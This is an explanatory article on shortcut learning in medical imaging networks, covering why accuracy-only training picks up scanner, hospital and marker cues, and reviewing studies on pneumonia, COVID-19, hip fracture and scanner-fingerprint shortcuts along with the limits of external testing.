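# Shortcut learning in medical imaging, and whether experts' feature priorities make networks more robust

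## How training for accuracy chooses what a network learns

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system gets the right answers on its training data by using features that are not evidence for those answers. In medical imaging, where the task is usually to say whether an X-ray, scan or photograph shows a disease, these features include the marks of a particular scanner, a drain in the patient's chest and a surgeon's ink on the skin. A network that relies on them can do very well on images from the hospital that supplied its training data but badly on images from elsewhere. In one group of remedies, doctors tell the network which parts or properties of an image matter. This guidance may make the network more reliable, or it may only make its explanations look more medical. Finding out which has happened requires a test in which the shortcut feature no longer predicts the diagnosis.

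A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in an image x and returns a score f(x; w), where w stands for all the weights together. Training begins with n images for which somebody has already supplied the answer, or label, y. The standard recipe is accuracy-only training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the weights that make the average error on those images as small as possible:

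minimise over w: (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

The sum runs over the n training images, and the loss, ℓ, grows as the network's score moves further from the label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to minimise this sum. Each step takes a small batch of images, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The formula has terms for images, labels and weights, but none for lungs or skin, and none that separates a tumour from a ruler lying next to it.

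### Overfitting and shortcut learning

A network with enough weights can overfit, which means it fits its training images too closely. It may, for example, learn a speckle of noise that happened to appear in several of the cancer cases. Developers routinely check for overfitting by splitting the images at random before training, keeping one part back, and testing the finished network on that part. The held-out images lack the speckle, so an overfitted network scores noticeably worse on them than on the training images.

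A shortcut also passes a test on held-out images from the same source as the training images. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who cannot easily walk. The scanner's imprint then correlates with severe arthritis in both the training and held-out images, because a random split leaves both sets reflecting the hospital's habits. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use nested sets of decision rules to distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. Many rules fit the training data. Only some of these also work on held-out data from the same source, which excludes overfitted rules. A smaller set also works when the data change systematically, and only this last test excludes shortcuts.

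Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller. In *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient, three of the same researchers argue that there is no reason to expect a network to learn shape when position also solves the problem as posed. The network's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the most common type in image analysis, could not have used position this way.

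### How tests can hide or expose a shortcut

Medical studies usually report performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the network scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure is convenient because it does not depend on where a clinic sets its alarm threshold. But it averages over all such pairs, so a high AUROC can hide poor performance on some patients.

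A network that reads only a scanner mark can achieve a respectable AUROC without detecting disease. If the mark appears on 90% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones, then in 81% of diseased-healthy pairs only the diseased image has the mark. Another 18% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Scoring aligned and misaligned test cases separately reveals the shortcut. The AUROC is 1 on aligned cases, where the mark points to the right label, and 0 on misaligned cases, where it points to the wrong one. If the mark later appears at random, the AUROC is 0.5.

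Sorting cases this way requires somebody to know what the shortcut is. An external test avoids that requirement by using data from a hospital or other source that contributed nothing to training and has different institutional habits. Such a difference between training data and later data is called a distribution shift. However, a second hospital differs from the first in its patients, machines and labelling all at once, so a drop in AUROC does not show which difference caused it. An external test can also miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. For example, a chest drain marks a collapsed lung that doctors have already treated, and it may be as useful a clue in one hospital as in the other.

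In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) found eight meanings of "robustness" across 274 studies, including tolerance of missing data, wrong labels and deliberate attacks. In the narrower sense that matters for shortcuts, a network is robust if it keeps its performance when a shortcut disappears or reverses, or when the images come from another hospital.

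### Any predictive signal lowers the loss

A network can learn to use a scanner mark because the loss falls whenever the score moves closer to the label, regardless of which feature produced the improvement. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) based a definition and then an experiment on this observation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function g(x) that turns an image into a number, and codes the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging small change δ to the image, so that the average of the minimum over δ of y · g(x + δ) is also above zero. Some features meet only the first condition. They predict well, but a change too small for a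 person to see can make them indicate the wrong label. Training for accuracy alone depends only on the correlation, so it does not exclude these fragile features.

To show that such features exist in ordinary data, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered each training photograph until a trained network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the altered training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new network trained on it still correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection on which guessing gives 10% accuracy and ordinary training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so everything visible pointed to the wrong answer, and a network trained on it still reached 43.7%.

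Some imperceptible attacks do not work through a feature of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for that, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) goes further by distinguishing adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular set of weights and exploit no predictive pattern in the data. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence about what a network normally uses. The relabelling experiment is much better evidence, because a second network could not learn to classify real photographs from a blind spot in the first.

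Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five medical datasets that range from tissue slides to chest X-rays. Networks that could learn only from fragile features reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The team then did the reverse. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case small changes to the images during training, pushes a network away from fragile features. They compared it with ordinary training on clean test images and on images that had undergone blurring, noise, compression and similar corruptions. These are the balanced accuracies for two of the datasets:

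| Dataset | Clean images, ordinary training | Clean images, adversarial training | Corrupted images, ordinary training | Corrupted images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

So the fragile features help networks classify familiar images but do harm on altered ones. Across the five datasets, discouraging these features lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points, and it helped on corrupted images in every dataset except the pneumonia set. The experiment was limited because the images were only 32 pixels across, all the networks had the same design, and the distribution shift was artificial, with no images from a new hospital.

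Fragile features also differ from shortcuts. A fragile feature might remain predictive in every hospital. A shortcut such as a metal marker or a thick line of ink can count as a robust feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because no invisible change to the pixels will remove it. Adversarial training therefore offers no obvious protection against this kind of shortcut.

### Many solutions with the same score

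If several sets of features predict the label equally well, the training data don't show which of them the network should use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks with equally good held-out performance. Some of those networks may rely on sound evidence and others on shortcuts, and the procedure cannot distinguish between them.

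A small example from Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, makes this exact. Let the quantity to predict be Y = C + U. Here C is evidence that doctors already know about, such as a bone spur in an arthritic knee, and U is real evidence that no one has yet named. A shortcut S, such as the type of scanner, happens to equal C throughout the training data. Consider the predictors

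Ŷ = (1 − t)C + U + tS

where t can be any number. Put C in place of S and the terms in t cancel, so every one of these predictors has zero training error. Held-out data from the same source give zero error too. At t = 0 the predictor uses only real evidence, and at t = 1 it has replaced the known evidence entirely with the shortcut.

A common way to choose t is to minimize the sum of the squared weights, (1 − t)² + 1 + t², which is lowest at t = 0.5. Gradient descent reaches the same answer here if all weights start at zero. C and S have the same value in every training case, so each step changes their two weights by the same amount. The two weights therefore stay equal, and since they must add up to 1, each ends at 0.5.

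When the predictor is applied to new data in which S is independent of C, its error is Y − Ŷ = t(C − S). If all the variables have unit variance and C and S have the same mean, the mean squared error is t² × (1 + 1) = 2t². With t = 0.5 this is 0.5, while the predictor that relied on real evidence would still have an error of zero. If S reverses, so that S = −C and both have mean zero, the mean squared error is 4t², which is 1 at t = 0.5. The prediction is then just U, because the shortcut cancels out the known evidence.

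The starting weights also matter. If the weight on C starts at a and the weight on S starts at b, the difference between them stays constant during training, which ends at t = (1 − a + b)/2. Starting values of a = 0.2 and b = −0.2 give t = 0.3, and swapping them gives t = 0.7. The two runs differ only in these starting values, which have no medical meaning. Both have zero error before the shift, but after it their errors are 0.18 and 0.98.

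D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of divergence in a system designed for clinical use. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers that initialised the last stage of training. The networks had similar AUROCs on a standard test set. Their AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data (p = 0.007), though the size of that spread is uncertain because the camera supplied only 287 test images. The contrast was larger among fifty networks trained on ordinary photographs, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on normal images and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones.

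Some shortcuts arise from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural conflict, which they distinguish from underspecification. In these cases, the shortcut carries information that the rest of the image lacks. A dermatologist who circles a suspicious mole may have felt it or asked about its history, so the ink adds to what the pixels of the mole reveal, and the most accurate predictor for that clinic has to use it. When a network is underspecified, several solutions are equally accurate, and doctors can steer it to the sound one without losing accuracy at the clinic where it was trained. In a structural conflict, they can expect to give up some of that accuracy for robustness.

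The example also shows a risk of restricting the network to known evidence. A predictor limited to C never picks up U. If U is unrelated to C, that predictor's mean squared error is 1 both before and after the shift, which is twice the half-and-half predictor's error when the shortcut becomes random.

### Why simple features win

The example depends on S following exactly from C and U. Wang and colleagues point out that when it doesn't, there is one best solution, which a linear predictor will find given enough data. This largely removes the problem for linear predictors, but deep networks lack this safeguard because they are biased towards simple features.

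Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong the bias can be. They trained a network on pairs of images joined one above the other. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 sat above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. They then shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Shuffling the photographs left performance unchanged, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance, so the network had learned nothing usable from the photographs.

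In experiments on synthetic data, a feature counted as simpler if the boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The bias toward simple features persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones, and neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training reliably removed it. Because the data were designed to make the simple feature very simple, these results show that the extreme case is possible, but not how often medical images come close to it.

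Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, replaced the single idea of simplicity with two quantities, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, and it rises in cases such as when the feature has a larger amplitude or covers more pixels. When a shortcut was 64 times stronger in the input than the genuine feature, networks came to rely on it even though it was right only 85% of the time and the genuine feature was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse. A standard image network showed the same bias when the shortcut was a coloured circle four times as prominent as the square that predicted the label better. If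 this carries over to radiology, the overall grey tone that a scanner gives an image has an advantage over a small nodule before training begins.

Training dynamics help to explain why the network does not learn the unused feature later. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network on a problem where the true label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly all cases. They proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the aligned cases, where the shortcut matches the label, with a wide margin, those cases add little to the gradient and progress on the true rule stalls. If misaligned cases are rare enough, the trained network gets almost every aligned case right and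 almost every misaligned case wrong, even though it has seen roughly as much data as it would have needed to learn the true rule without a shortcut. The theorem covers only near-perfect shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of the training cases is misaligned, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

It would be natural to hope that more data solves the problem. Geirhos and colleagues were doubtful in 2020, since large datasets have systematic biases too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more exact answer. They model a network as a compressor that picks the rule with the lowest total cost:

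cost = length of the rule + N × excess error per case

where N is the number of training cases and both terms are in bits. A shortcut makes for a short rule with more errors, and a sound medical rule is longer with fewer. The sound rule wins once N exceeds the difference in length divided by the difference in error. So far more data helps. But with yet more data a third rule can win, longer again, which works out the source of each image and exploits the habits of that source. This resembles what pneumonia networks did when they recognised the hospital. In experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, real networks moved through these stages much as the theory predicts. A larger dataset from the same few hospitals may therefore remove a crude shortcut and make room for a subtler one.

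Other recent work shows that the choice of optimiser affects shortcut learning, but doesn't identify one that reliably prevents it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes networks learn different features at more even rates, on images of digits with an extra pixel that reveals the label. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours correct features. This is unlikely to hold in general, because the network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed was trained on batches and still learned the shortcut. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports more success in simple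 settings with a method that pushes networks to learn additional features and needs no information about the shortcut. However, learning more features helps only if the right ones are then given weight.

### Saliency maps and expert priorities

To find out which features a trained network uses, researchers often use saliency maps, which are heat maps that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. The simplest kind takes the gradient of the network's score with respect to each pixel, so the map is bright where a small change in the pixel's brightness would change the score a lot. Grad-CAM, a common variant, does the calculation on the network's internal feature maps and gives a smoother, coarser picture. Mouton and colleagues compared the maps of two networks for a kidney scan. The map of an adversarially trained network concentrated on relevant anatomy and stayed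 there when they perturbed the image slightly. The map of a network that depended on fragile features looked almost like noise and changed with the perturbation.

A map shows where a network is sensitive but reveals little about what it has detected there. A bright patch over the lung might reflect pneumonia or the lung's overall grey tone, which depends on the scanner. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that forcing explanations to look sensible to people can hide predictive features that the network still uses. A tidier map therefore does not prove that a network is robust, and a claim that expert guidance works needs support from results on misaligned cases or external data.

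Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable networks will require people to build human priorities into training. Experts can supply these priorities by marking the image regions that matter or letting researchers record their eye movements. They can also name the clinical findings (or concepts) from which the network must make its prediction, or choose a related diagnosis whose features the network can reuse. If they identify a shortcut, developers can rebalance the data or add an explanation penalty, a term that raises the loss when saliency falls in the wrong place.

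## Pneumonia and COVID-19: networks that recognised the hospital

Hospitals differ in how many of their patients have a given disease and in how their X-rays look. Together these differences create a shortcut, because a network that recognises where an image came from can estimate the chance of disease without finding any disease in it. To see whether networks do this, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources:

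| Source | Images | Patients | Images labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Part of the gap reflects differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana images all came from outpatients. Labelling probably widened the gap, because the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

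Zech and colleagues trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, all with the same design. They kept Indiana for the external test. These are the AUROCs:

| Training images | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

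The two single-hospital networks did significantly worse on each other's images than on their own, though neither did significantly worse on images from Indiana. Oddly, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, far higher than on either hospital's images separately. On each hospital's images, it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, so adding a second hospital had hardly changed its ability to detect pneumonia in either place.

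### How the hospital alone raises the AUROC

The pooled score is high because most of the pairs that go into it compare patients from different hospitals. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 images, of which 340 show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 3,000, of which 30 do. A program ignores the content of the images and gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Hospital A accounts for 340 of the 370 pneumonia images (91.9%), and hospital B for 2,970 of the 3,630 others (81.8%). If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, there are three possible outcomes:

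- The pneumonia image is from A and the other is from B, in 75.2% of pairs. The program ranks these correctly.
- Both images are from the same hospital, in 23.3% of pairs. These are ties and count as half.
- The pneumonia image is from B and the other is from A, in 1.5% of pairs. The program ranks these wrongly.

The AUROC is therefore 0.752 + 0.233/2, or about 0.87. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is 0.5. Zech and colleagues did the same with their real test images, scoring each only by its hospital's average pneumonia rate, and got an AUROC of 0.861.

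The same arithmetic explains the overall AUROC of 0.931. In the real test data, roughly three quarters of the pairs mixed the two hospitals. The network's AUROCs on pairs from the same hospital were only 0.733 and 0.805, so it must have ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly to reach 0.931. Nearly all the mixed pairs combined a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, so the network could have ranked those correctly just by recognising the hospital.

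The pooled score of 0.931 had overstated the network's skill from the start. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is no lower than its scores within Mount Sinai and within the NIH, so the fall doesn't show that the network lost skill at a new hospital. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Even so, the difference would matter a great deal to a clinic that believed the pooled result. With the alarm threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 70.6% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled test set but only 23.0% of those in Indiana.

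### What identified the hospital

A network trained to identify the hospital instead of the disease was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One strong clue was the metal letter that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The regions belonged to the network's last layer, where each one can also reflect pixels some distance away, so the result does not prove that every part of the X-ray reveals the hospital. Still, confining a network to areas marked by radiologists may not remove the shortcut, because those areas may reveal the hospital too.

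Training and testing at a single hospital does not solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient group and 32.8% in the emergency group. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

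None of this yet shows that the pneumonia network used the hospital's imprint, only that it could have. For that, Zech and colleagues varied the usefulness of the shortcut. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changed how the cases were split. The column for the hospital alone follows from the rates by the same calculation as above, and the other two give the networks' AUROCs:

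| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did as well in Indiana as on internal tests. As the rates diverged, its internal score rose by up to 0.16, while its Indiana scores fell. The confidence intervals for the Indiana scores are wide and overlap, so chance may explain some of the drop. This is much better evidence of shortcut learning than a simple external test, because only the link between hospital and disease changed.

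### COVID-19: a separate source for each diagnosis

In 2020 many research groups wanted to train networks on COVID-19 X-rays, but few were available. Several groups took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another, so an image's source perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this worst-case confounding. They rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, taking the positive images from a public repository of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites. The negatives were the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used.

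They also assembled a second dataset that they expected to be safer. All its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positives from the regional hospital system and 96,270 negatives from one hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

Networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Valencia images. Those trained on the Valencia data scored 0.995 on held-out Valencia images and 0.70 on the first dataset, so using data from a single region did not prevent the drop. A 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School reported that accuracy fell by half. More exactly, the AUROC's margin over chance fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26 for networks trained on the first dataset.

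DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Networks with too much capacity might be especially prone to shortcuts, but simpler models had the same gap. The labels might also have meant different things. Images in journals tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. When the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19, the AUROC was still 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally.

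The researchers first used saliency maps to find out which features the networks had used. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Replacing the 10% of pixels that the maps rated highest changed the networks' scores more than replacing random pixels did, so the maps had identified pixels that the networks relied on.

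Next they trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the other to do the reverse. Training penalised the pair if an image passed through both came back changed, which discouraged needless alterations. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The diagnostic networks usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. Because the generators changed medical and irrelevant features together, the experiment could not show how much each contributed.

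Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time. They swapped the side markers, which are letters in the corner of the image, between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to about one half. In the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability was still almost 99%. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the score far more than random patches did. These edits show that the network responded to features with no medical meaning, but they involved too few images to measure how much each feature contributed to its total performance.

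Some standard remedies cannot work on data like these. Unsupervised domain adaptation, for example, trains a network to discard whatever identifies an image's source, which also removes the information about the diagnosis if the two match perfectly. Collecting different data is more practical. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that new network designs had made little difference, while better data had made a large one. He and DeGrave recommended that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

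Other COVID-19 research had similar problems. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) found only one earlier study of CT scans that had tested its network on an independent dataset, and that network's accuracy had dropped from 87.68% to 56.16%. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a 2025 paper that gives shortcut learning as a major reason. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School that such networks were rarely or never used clinically, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

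### Hip fractures: matching the patients and the paperwork

Researchers can break the link between a shortcut and a disease by testing a network at a different hospital, or by choosing test cases from the same hospital for which the link does not hold. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, could do the latter because they had detailed records for 23,602 hip X-rays, of which 3% showed a fracture. The records contained five facts about each patient, including age and any recent fall, and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

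The team passed each X-ray through a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fitted simple classifiers to the features it produced. The classifiers predicted all 19 recorded facts better than chance, with an AUROC of 1.00 for scanner model, 0.79 for priority orders and 0.78 for fractures. A classifier given only data on how the hospital handled the case, without the image, predicted fractures better, with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

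Badgeley and colleagues then tested the image classifier on several sets of X-rays. Each contained the same 207 fracture images and about as many images without a fracture, which the team chose to resemble the fracture cases more and more closely:

| What the comparison images matched | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient facts | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

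The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier was no better than guessing once the comparison cases had similar patients, scanners and paperwork.

Networks can detect hip fractures. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the exercise with a stronger network by Gale and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched cases, though this test was easier to pass because there were fewer recorded facts to match on. The difference makes sense because the weaker classifier had only 572 fracture images to learn from and used features designed for everyday photographs, which made the scanner much easier to detect than a thin crack in the bone.

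A network's use of patient facts can cause problems even when those facts are real evidence. A doctor who knows that an elderly patient has just fallen will suspect a fracture. If the network's score partly reflects the same age and fall, a doctor who adds the score to that suspicion counts the evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as if they were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the facts together. The loss is small, but it would be hard for a doctor to correct because the score doesn't show which facts it reflects.

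### Recognising the machine

More recent experiments isolate the effect of the scanner. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients at one university hospital. The task was to tell whether a slice through the breast contained a tumour. In the training and validation sets, all tumour slices came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all tumour-free slices came from 3-tesla scanners. The test set came from 150 randomly chosen patients and had no such link between scanner and tumour.

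Two networks of different designs reached 99% accuracy on the validation images. On the test images they scored 52% and 55%, while networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen patients scored 77% and 81%. The shortcut networks had labelled the 1.5-tesla images as tumours and the 3-tesla images as healthy, although people cannot tell them apart by eye. Results were similar when the team instead turned the tumour-free slices upside down.

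Won and colleagues also tied the label to the patient's ethnicity or menopausal status. Test accuracy then stayed at 69% to 72%, even though these features also predicted the label perfectly in training. The datasets differed in size, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that how much a network relies on a shortcut depends on how easily the network can extract it, as well as on how well it predicts the label.

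A perfect link between scanner and diagnosis is unusual outside datasets like the COVID-19 ones. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied weaker links. Photoacoustic imaging fires laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The team had calf images from 295 people, taken on two machines of the same model. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

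The machines left different traces, such as streaks from broken sensors and rings of electrical noise. Bender and colleagues corrected these faults as well as they could, but a network still identified the machine with an AUROC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 on patches of tissue 3 millimetres across when they included all the wavelengths of light. The network received nothing outside the patch, so this result is stronger evidence that a machine's imprint can be present throughout an image than the results for regions in the pneumonia study.

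The team then trained networks to detect the disease while varying its correlation with the machine. If half the people are ill and each machine scans half the people, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the people on one machine are ill and 25% on the other. A network trained on data with this correlation did well on test data that shared it, but its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation in the test data weakened and then reversed. A network trained with no correlation did about equally well on every test set. Bias was already evident at a training correlation of 0.25, which means that 62.5% of the people on one machine are ill and 37.5% on the other. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a small study.

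Even a weak correlation had an effect because the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUROC was only about 0.77. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical ones might leave less distinct traces. Balancing the training data removed the bias but meant discarding images, a real loss with only 295 people.

### Whether an external test is enough

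An external test at least reveals that an internal score is too high. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, found that this is still a problem for common network designs. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system:

| Finding | Network | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on MIMIC-CXR |
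|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | DenseNet-121 | 0.935 | 0.810 |
| Collapsed lung | ResNet-50 | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Fluid around the lung | DenseNet-121 | 0.926 | 0.853 |
| Fluid around the lung | ResNet-50 | 0.932 | 0.855 |

For collapsed lungs, a developer who chose the network with the better internal score would have chosen the one with the worse external score. The evidence for this reversal is weak because the internal test set had only 202 images and the confidence intervals overlap. Zhang and colleagues had also used those images to pick the best version of each network, which tends to inflate the internal scores and therefore the drop from internal to external scores.

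The networks' confidence scores could not replace an external test. Zhang and colleagues adjusted them by temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number so that its predicted probabilities better match how often it is right. They chose the number using CheXpert, but on MIMIC-CXR the adjustment made both networks more confident in their wrong answers for both findings.

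A good external result can also be misleading if the same shortcut works in both datasets. In the COVID-19 data, women made up 35.8% of the images in the repository that supplied the positive cases and 43.5% of the NIH images. The corresponding figures for the Valencia data were 43.2% and 50.9%. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex in external images with an AUROC of at least 0.94, so they could use being male as a clue to COVID-19 in both datasets. The clue was weak, since a gap of 7.7 percentage points alone gives an AUROC of only 0.54. Patient positioning also partly carried over as a clue. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They may well be right, but they did not measure how much of the external score depended on shared clues.

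A single external test also covers only some of the conditions in which a network may be used. Performance can vary even within one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 network had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

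### Estimating performance without external data

Hospitals often cannot share images, so developers want to predict from their own data how well a network will perform elsewhere. Several of the methods above help. Developers can calculate the AUROC they would get by predicting the diagnosis from the hospital or scanner alone, and score the network separately within each source. If they have good records, they can also match cases as Badgeley and colleagues did.

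Bender and colleagues' method comes closest to forecasting how a network will perform at a new hospital. They resampled their internal test set so that the correlation between machine and disease took different values, including reversed ones, and plotted the AUROC against it. A developer can use this curve to estimate the AUROC at a clinic where the machine no longer indicates the disease. The method requires a record of which machine took each image, and both ill and healthy people from every machine. The worst-case COVID-19 datasets contain no cases that break the correlation, so there is nothing to resample. The curve also covers only the shortcut that the developer thought to vary, and a new hospital may differ in many other ways.

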